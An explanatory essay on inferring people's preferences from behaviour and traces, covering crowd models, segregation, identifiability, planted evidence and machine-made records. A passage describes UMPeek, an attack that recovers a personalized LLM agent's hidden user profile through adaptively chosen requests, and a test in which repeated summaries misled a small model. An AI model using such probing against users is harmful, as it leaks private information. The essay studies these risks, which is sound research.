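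With thousands of people, modeling how each responds to every other becomes impractical. A *mean-field game* instead models one typical person responding to the distribution of the whole population. In equilibrium, if everyone followed the plan that is best for this person given that distribution, the same distribution would result. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) describes the inverse problem as recovering the individual reward that explains the observed equilibrium.

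Some of these methods still need demonstrations. The method in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) can handle taxi drivers with different, unknown preferences, but it infers these from recorded individual journeys. The method in *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (Thöni, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) needs only the changing distribution of the crowd. It starts with an estimate of the costs that people are trying to minimise, works backwards in time to find one person's best plan, then works forwards to find the crowd that such plans would create. It repeats these two steps until the plan and the crowd agree, then compares the result with the real crowd and adjusts the costs.

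Thöni and colleagues applied the program to arrivals and departures at five bike-share stations in Midtown Manhattan. On weekdays, it fitted the data better than a model whose riders did not plan ahead, when both used similarly simple background rates. When the researchers specified that a station would close, the simulated riders began avoiding it beforehand. This behavior is plausible, but the researchers did not compare it with a real closure. They also had to choose the form of the riders' cost function in advance, and they warn that the method can transfer poorly from weekday commuting to weekend leisure rides, when riders want different things.

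### Commuters in Los Angeles

*Learning Behavioral Parameters of Network Equilibrium Models from Aggregate Mobility Data* (Hong and Kim, 2026) applies a similar approach to an entire county. In the model, each commuter chooses a workplace, a means of transport and a route. These choices create congestion, which affects the choices. The program searches for tastes whose equilibrium reproduces observed averages, such as the average distance to work.

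The data came from public records of where 3.69 million workers in Los Angeles County lived and worked, how people in each neighbourhood travelled, and how many vehicles passed 1,593 freeway detectors. Hong and Kim fitted the model to 2,250 neighbourhoods and tested its predictions on another 225.

Researchers cannot tell from the averages how sharply people respond to differences between their options, such as a slightly faster and a slightly slower route. They usually fix the parameters for this sensitivity, called *scales*, by convention. Hong and Kim instead chose the scales that gave the best predictions for the 225 test neighbourhoods.

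| | Conventional scales | Calibrated scales |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an extra hour's travel on the odds of choosing a means of transport | +86% | −26% |
| Variation in test commuting flows explained | 61% | 62% |
| Overlap between predicted and actual commutes (1 = identical) | 0.785 | 0.804 |

With the conventional scales, commuters appeared to prefer longer journeys. The preferences inferred with the calibrated version were more plausible. Doubling the number of jobs at a workplace multiplied the odds of someone choosing it by 1.6, and the odds of choosing a workplace 20 kilometres away were 40% lower than for one 10 kilometres away.

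The two versions predicted commutes almost equally well, so good predictions are weak evidence that the inferred tastes are right. The preference for longer journeys was absurd and therefore easy to recognise as a mistake, but a false preference for, say, tree-lined streets would be much harder to spot. The data may have contributed to the problem. They did not link people's means of transport to their workplaces, so Hong and Kim had to assume that people from one neighbourhood split between driving, transit and the other options in the same proportions wherever they worked.

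### Separation without a wish for it

People's preferences, even when correctly inferred, may look very different from the outcome they produce together. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this with a 1971 model of segregation. He later described a version for readers to try on a chessboard, with two kinds of coin standing for two groups of people. The 60 coins fill every square except the corners, with the two kinds alternating. A person with six to eight neighbours wants at least three from their own group, and a person with three to five neighbours wants at least two. Everyone is content at the start. Those in the middle, for example, have four neighbours from each group.

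The player then removes 20 coins at random and adds five in random places. Some coins now have too few neighbours of their own kind, so they move to the nearest square where they have enough. Each move can leave the old neighbours with too few of their own kind and give the new ones a neighbour of the other kind, so more coins move. The mixed board gradually separates into clusters.

In a widely used computer version of Schelling's segregation model, everyone wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them. The population starts well mixed, with about 50% similar neighbours on average, and typically settles at around 70%. An observer who assumed people had chosen this pattern would greatly overestimate how much they wanted to live among their own kind, because an alternating chessboard pattern would have satisfied them too.

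An observer who simulated people's moves could better infer what they wanted, because people who insisted that 70% of their neighbours be like them would separate almost completely. But the observer would have to know that people had moved freely. If landlords turned some tenants away, clusters could form even among people who wanted to live in mixed neighbourhoods.

### The overgrazed common

Everyone in Schelling's model is content at the end, even if nobody sought the pattern. But on an overgrazed common, everyone can end up with an outcome they would gladly trade for another. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pasture, and each keeps one or two cows. Each cow gives 10 units of milk if there are two cows on the pasture, 6 if there are three, and 4 if there are four. The table shows Alice's milk first, then Bob's.

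| | Bob keeps one cow | Bob keeps two cows |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps one cow | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Alice keeps two cows | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Alice gets two more units by keeping a second cow whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. So they each keep two cows and get 8 units, although both would prefer that each keep one cow and get 10 units.

If a robot finds four cows on the worn pasture and assumes that one person owns them all, it will misjudge what people want. An owner who wanted only milk would keep two cows, which give 20 units in total, whereas four give 16. To explain the larger herd, the robot would have to infer that the owner values each cow at more than two units apart from its milk, or wants to get rid of the grass. It might then try to help by bringing more cows.

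A robot that knew there were two owners would only need to assume that each wanted milk. It still could not conclude that they were indifferent to the grass, because Alice would keep her second cow even if she valued the grass it ate, as long as that grass was worth less than two units to her.

Restraint can be just as ambiguous. If Alice kept only one cow, she might value Bob's milk more than half as much as her own. Or she might be indifferent to Bob but find that looking after a cow takes her more than two units of effort. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) studies this problem in large populations and proves results about when equilibrium behaviour can identify both people's altruism and how much effort their work takes.

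### Unequal power over a shared place

The state of a shared place may more closely reflect the wishes of the people with the most power to change it. Suppose Alice and Bob share an office that is at 20 degrees, and the temperature is an average of what each of them wants, weighted by their influence. If they have equal influence, Alice might want 18 degrees and Bob 22. If the thermostat is beside Alice's desk and she has three-quarters of the influence, she might want 19 and Bob 23. If she controls the thermostat alone, the temperature is no evidence of what Bob wants.

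In a market, a person's influence on the outcome depends partly on money. Berry and colleagues allow for this by including income in their model, since the same price is a greater sacrifice for a poorer household. But in the sales figures, a family that badly wants a car and cannot afford one still looks the same as a family that would not want a car at any price, because neither bought one. A city planning its bus routes needs to tell these families apart, though a car maker forecasting sales may not.

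*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) describes a similar difference among travellers. Business travellers care mainly about time, leisure travellers are much more sensitive to cost, and commuters are in between. If a toll reduces crowding on a bridge, the people still crossing will be those most willing to pay, who may not be those who benefit most from a quick journey. A planner who wants the best traffic pattern for everyone has to decide how to compare one group's gains with another's, which can't be worked out from traffic counts.

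A robot that learns from the state of a shared place can make power imbalances worse. Suppose most people in an office keep the mugs on a high shelf, but one colleague uses a wheelchair and cannot reach them. A robot that infers where mugs belong from where they usually are will learn the preference of the people who can reach the shelf. If somebody leaves a mug on the counter for that colleague, the robot will put it back on the shelf.

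## What traces leave undecided and what can settle it

Bob's bedroom floor is usually covered in clothes. He may like it that way, or he may want a tidy room and be too busy to keep one. Suppose the floor would be covered on nine days out of ten in either case. If a robot looked in every day for ten years, its observations would be equally probable under both explanations, so it would never learn which was true. The difference matters because tidying the room would please Bob if he wants it tidy but annoy him if he likes it as it is.

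*Identifiability* is whether enough data of the available kind could single out one answer. Having too little data is a different problem, because collecting more can fix it. If a busy Bob cleared the floor on 5% of days and an untidy Bob on 2%, ten clear days out of 200 would favour the busy Bob by about 26 to 1, assuming the days were independent. If the two probabilities were equal, observing more days would not help tell which Bob it was.

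Beliefs cause the same difficulty. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe Beth, who takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have set out for a noodle shop in the area without knowing it was closed. Her route fits both explanations, but she likes noodles best only in the second.

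Oxygen in the air is an extreme case, because people want it but did not put it there. It would be there even if they didn't care about it, so its presence is no evidence that they want it. Shah and colleagues' algorithm would miss this preference, and might also infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since they have put so much there. A household robot can do little damage with this mistake, but a system able to change the atmosphere would have to learn from other evidence, such as the fact that people die without oxygen.

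### Ambiguities that stay hidden until something changes

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour leaves some questions open. In the vase example, Alice's odds of taking the safe route depended on her reliability, β, multiplied by the value she placed on the vase. A β of 1 and a value of three units give the same odds as a β of 3 and a value of one. Her choices alone therefore can't show whether she valued the vase highly but acted unreliably, or valued it less and acted more reliably. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a model omits something relevant, the inferred reward can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints. For example, a model that ignored Bob's working hours would attribute the effects of his lack of time to a preference for mess.

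Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose one reward function gives Alice five extra points whenever she enters the kitchen and takes five away whenever she leaves. These cancel over a round trip, so she behaves as if neither existed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind, even when the observer knows the environment dynamics. But if a builder added a back door with no penalty for leaving through it, the adjusted function would predict that Alice walks in circles to collect points.

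Economists often need to predict what people will do after such a change. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred car buyers' preferences under Denmark's high tax on new cars, then predicted the effects of lower rates, which the country had little experience with. A wrong account of those preferences could fit past sales but still mispredict sales under a lower tax.

### Simplicity and irrationality

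When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work for preferences. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

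If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour. Three absurd explanations would fit everything Bob does:

- Bob wants nothing, and his planner produces his usual actions regardless.
- Bob wants to do exactly what he does, and he is perfectly rational.
- Bob wants to avoid doing exactly what he does, and he always chooses the worst action available.

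A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. Bob may want a tidy room and plan imperfectly, but he would act the same way if he wanted an untidy room and planned, just as imperfectly, for the opposite of what he wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that reproduces Bob's behaviour must be at least about as long as the shortest description of that behaviour. The three absurd explanations add very little to this description, so they are close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Bob's actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann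 conclude that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones.

They prove the first part, given a reasonable programming language, but call the second a conjecture. One objection to the conjecture is that a complicated explanation may still be the shortest available. If people's brains contain something like wishes and a planner, the most compact description of Bob's behaviour might include both. An argument like theirs would also count against simplicity in physics, where someone could propose an empty initial universe and a law that lists every event since. Physicists don't usually take this as a reason to give up on simple laws.

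The mirror image is harder to dismiss, because reversing an explanation twice returns the original, so neither version can be much longer than the other. A small difference in length might still be enough to favor one version. If each extra binary digit halves an explanation's prior probability, one that is ten digits longer starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. But the choice of programming language can determine which version is longer, and Bob's wishes should not depend on that choice.

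The argument therefore leaves open whether simplicity could ever be enough, but it gives a good reason not to rely on simplicity alone. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the most absurd explanations, but it would not decide between the busy Bob and the untidy one. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as a reasonable wish or a mistake *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's wishes and errors.

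### When more records cannot help

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, October 2026) proves a simpler result about *passive histories*, which are records that an observer collects without influencing them. If two possible worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, but a different action is right in each, any procedure that uses only those records will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds.

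Suppose the robot should tidy the room if Bob is busy and leave it alone if he is untidy by taste. Because the records are the same, the robot has the same chance of tidying in both cases. If that chance is 70%, the robot is right at most 30% of the time when Bob is untidy by taste. In general, the chances of the two actions cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be 50% or less, and the robot errs at least half the time in the case where that action is right. Longer records do not change this if they are also the same in both cases.

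Even with this result, the robot can be wrong less than half the time on average. If nine in ten people with messy floors are too busy to tidy, a robot that always tidies will be right for 90% of them. But it has to learn that proportion from something other than Bob's floor.

Alpay and Alpay also distinguish failing to identify the right action from choosing to postpone one. If the robot cannot tell whether Bob is tidy or untidy, leaving his clothes on the floor is still a decision, and it suits only an untidy Bob.

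### Objects that people place for others to read

People sometimes leave traces so that others will draw a conclusion from them. A hat on a chair can show that the seat is taken, and an ironing board in the street can reserve a parking space. As Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out, such objects do not physically stop anyone. They work because people realise that somebody put them there on purpose.

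Lopez-Brau models this as a choice by someone who finds an object in the way:

value of an option = own reward − effort + φ × (probability that the maker wants this option)

Here φ is how much the person wants to cooperate. Suppose Bob can use either of two doors, and the left one is worth three units more to him. Alice has put a broom across it, which takes one unit of effort to move. If Bob thinks the broom fell there, the left door is still better by two units. But suppose he knows Alice placed it, thinks there is a 90% chance she wants him to use the right door, and has a φ of 4. The right door is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the left one 3 − 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, so he goes right.

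When people expect someone to interpret the traces they leave, their effort is therefore a poor guide to how strongly they want something. Alice may care a lot about the door but use only a broom because she expects Bob to understand. A robot that assumed she acted only for the broom's physical effect would think she wanted the door to be slightly inconvenient to use, and might move the broom aside to be helpful.

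Lopez-Brau tested the model on 80 people, using maps of farms where a farmer had placed one to three boulders in front of some pomegranates. Half the participants learned that passing hikers would think the boulders were natural. The more boulders these participants saw, the more they thought the farmer expected hikers to want the fruit. The others learned that hikers would know who had placed the boulders. They inferred that a farmer who placed one boulder expected cooperative hikers, and that a farmer who placed several expected determined and less cooperative ones. The correlation between people's judgements and the model's was 0.97.

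In another experiment, the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, also understood that an object had been placed to ask people to keep away, so the inference does not seem to depend on knowing a particular convention. However, the model assumes that the observer knows how the scene looked before someone changed it, and a person who finds a broom in a corridor often doesn't know that.

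People also display signs of status for others to see. Suppose Alice would keep philosophy books by her bed with probability 0.6 if she loved philosophy and 0.1 if she did not. Finding them there favours the explanation that she loves philosophy by 6 to 1. In the living room, where visitors will see them, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.4, so the same books favour that explanation by only 2 to 1 and are better evidence of what she wants visitors to think.

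Planted evidence misleads readers who overlook this. Suppose somebody has eaten the last of the cake, and there are crumbs beside Alice's chair. The probability of finding crumbs there is 0.5 if Alice ate the cake and 0.05 if Bob ate it and didn't tamper with the scene, so the crumbs count against Alice by 10 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a guilty Bob would try to frame her, and that the crumbs would then be there with probability 0.5. The probability of the crumbs if Bob ate the cake rises to 0.14, and the ratio falls to about 3.6 to 1. If a guilty Bob were certain to try, the crumbs would favour neither explanation. Lopez-Brau allows for readers who defy the maker's wishes, but the farm experiment did not test whether people can detect a planted trace.

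### Traces left by machines

A robot or software agent can leave traces that look like someone's preference. Suppose a robot is 60% sure that Alice wants her mugs on the top shelf, so it puts them there. The next day it finds them there and treats their position as Alice's choice. It considers that choice nine times as likely if she wants them there as if she does not, so its confidence rises to 93%, and to over 99% the day after, although Alice has not touched the mugs. If she could easily have moved them, the fact that she left them is some evidence that she does not mind, but much weaker than if she had put them there herself.

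Generated code creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 50 files in a repository follow the same convention, but 45 came from one generated template. The 50 files then provide at most six independent observations, one from the template and five from the other files. Under the assumptions used for Jinja's filters, six independent choices favour a convention by 64 to 1, whereas treating all 50 files as independent would give odds of more than a quadrillion to one. If a language model chose the template's style and nobody reviewed it, only the other five files count, and the odds fall to 32 to 1.

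Alpay and Alpay formalise this by tracing each record back to the originals it came from. Copying one claim into five summaries adds no new original, so it should add no weight. The method requires a complete history of which records came from which, and even separate originals may share a cause.

They also tested whether repetition misleads a language model. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct 32 invented cases, with questions such as whether someone had agreed to have information disclosed, and added zero, one or five copies of a summary that contradicted the original record. The model answered each question twice, with the options in a different order each time.

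| How the model received the records | Correct without summaries | With one copy | With five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37 of 64 | 36 | 28 |
| Text with each source labelled | 45 of 64 | 34 | 32 |
| Labelled text, with summaries removed | 45 of 64 | 45 | 45 |

The model kept using the summaries even when they were labelled as machine-made. It stopped when they were removed, but only because it then received the same input every time. This is weak evidence about current agents, since the model was tiny and often changed its answer when the options were reordered. Still, it shows that a label alone may not be enough protection.

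Agreement among an agent's repeated summaries of its own notes doesn't show that they are correct either. Alpay and Alpay prove that a process can be certain to settle on a single answer even if that answer is wrong.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its user

An agent that has learned its user's preferences also leaves evidence of them in what it does for that user. If Alice's assistant suggests only vegetarian restaurants to a colleague who did not mention diet, the colleague may guess that Alice is vegetarian, though the assistant may have chosen the restaurants because they are good. If the assistant then orders vegetarian catering for a meeting, the guess becomes much more likely to be right.

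In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into an attack called UMPeek. The attacker sends ordinary requests and cannot see the agent's memory. UMPeek looks for choices the request left open, forms hypotheses about the user, and selects further requests where those hypotheses predict different behaviour. It keeps only claims that the agent's behaviour supports and never contradicts.

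Across nearly 49,000 tests, UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven other attacks scored 0.100. The measure combines how many of an attack's claims were right with how much of the hidden information it recovered, and 1 is perfect. On three commercial memory services, UMPeek scored 0.500 against 0.180. However, the researchers tested only facts that each service had definitely retained, and the histories belonged to invented users. Defences that altered the agent's responses still left much of the information recoverable. A stronger defence reduced the leak but also made the agent less useful, as one would expect when the same choices both help the user and reveal the preference.

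### Asking and intervening

Asking Bob is the easiest way to find out why his room is messy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot should tell Alice when the wishes it has inferred conflict with her instructions, and ask for more information. Asking her could also have settled whether she wanted the toy train to run or just to get rid of its batteries.

Asking takes people's time, and agents told to stop and ask more often finish fewer office tasks. The answers are not always reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Bob may also be embarrassed to admit that he likes the mess, or may never have considered whether he does.

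An observer can instead change something so that the explanations predict different results. Suppose the robot does Bob's shopping to give him a free Saturday. If his room is messy because he has been too busy, he might tidy it that day with probability 0.7. If he is simply untidy, the probability might be 0.1. If both explanations start out equally likely, a tidy room on Sunday would raise the probability of the "too busy" explanation from 50% to 88%, while a messy room would lower it to 25%. The environment edits described earlier, which move objects while a robot repeats a fixed motion, help for the same reason.

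UMPeek provides unusually direct evidence that the choice of test matters. In one comparison, it scored 0.651 when it chose its follow-up requests based on earlier answers and 0.281 when it used a fixed sequence. Both versions used about 15 requests, so the higher score did not come from making more requests.

Experiments in people's homes can be intrusive, and an observer that controls someone's circumstances can manipulate them. Changing the circumstances also leaves some ambiguities unresolved. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their absurd explanations can still fit Bob's actions no matter how many situations the observer tries, because each explanation can specify what he does in all of them.

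### Dated histories and justified priors

A dated history can sometimes replace an experiment. If the clothes pile up during weeks of late shifts and disappear during holidays, Bob is probably too busy to pick them up. If they stay on the floor through the holidays too, he probably likes them there or doesn't mind. One photograph of the room would not distinguish these cases, and an average over the year might not either. But if Bob never has a holiday, even a perfect record will not show what he does with the clothes when he has time.

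Histories also need more storage than summaries. Alpay and Alpay prove that a summary from which any of *n* independent yes-or-no facts can be recovered needs at least *n* bits. An agent that compresses years of records into a short note will therefore lose information, which may include the dates that distinguish the two Bobs. But the full record is a detailed account of somebody's private life, which a personalised agent may reveal through its choices.

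Even a full history needs interpretation. In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Counting the visits suggests she prefers doughnuts. But if she set out for the café and gave in when she passed the doughnut shop, she may prefer the café and be bad at resisting temptation.

Their model represents temptation by dividing a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the bias. If *k* = 1 and the delay is measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes her mind on day 30. The model infers wishes, beliefs and this bias together. For the three meals, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a model without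 temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

That probability depends on the model's priors, and it rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of random mistakes. In a separate experiment, 120 people who knew that the traveller had previously preferred the café also rated temptation as the best explanation for a similar route. This supports the prior as a description of how people judge one another, but the traveller was fictional, so their judgments could not be checked against a real person's preference.

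Researchers could also try to learn people's biases from data. Shah told AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, that this was attractive because existing methods assumed people acted optimally, which is clearly false. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is promising to start with a roughly rational planner and adjust it to fit what people do, but that starting point is an assumption about the planner. They also cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. If Bob's neighbours call him lazy and his family calls him overworked, a robot that learns its prior from one group will reach a conclusion about him that the other group disagrees with.
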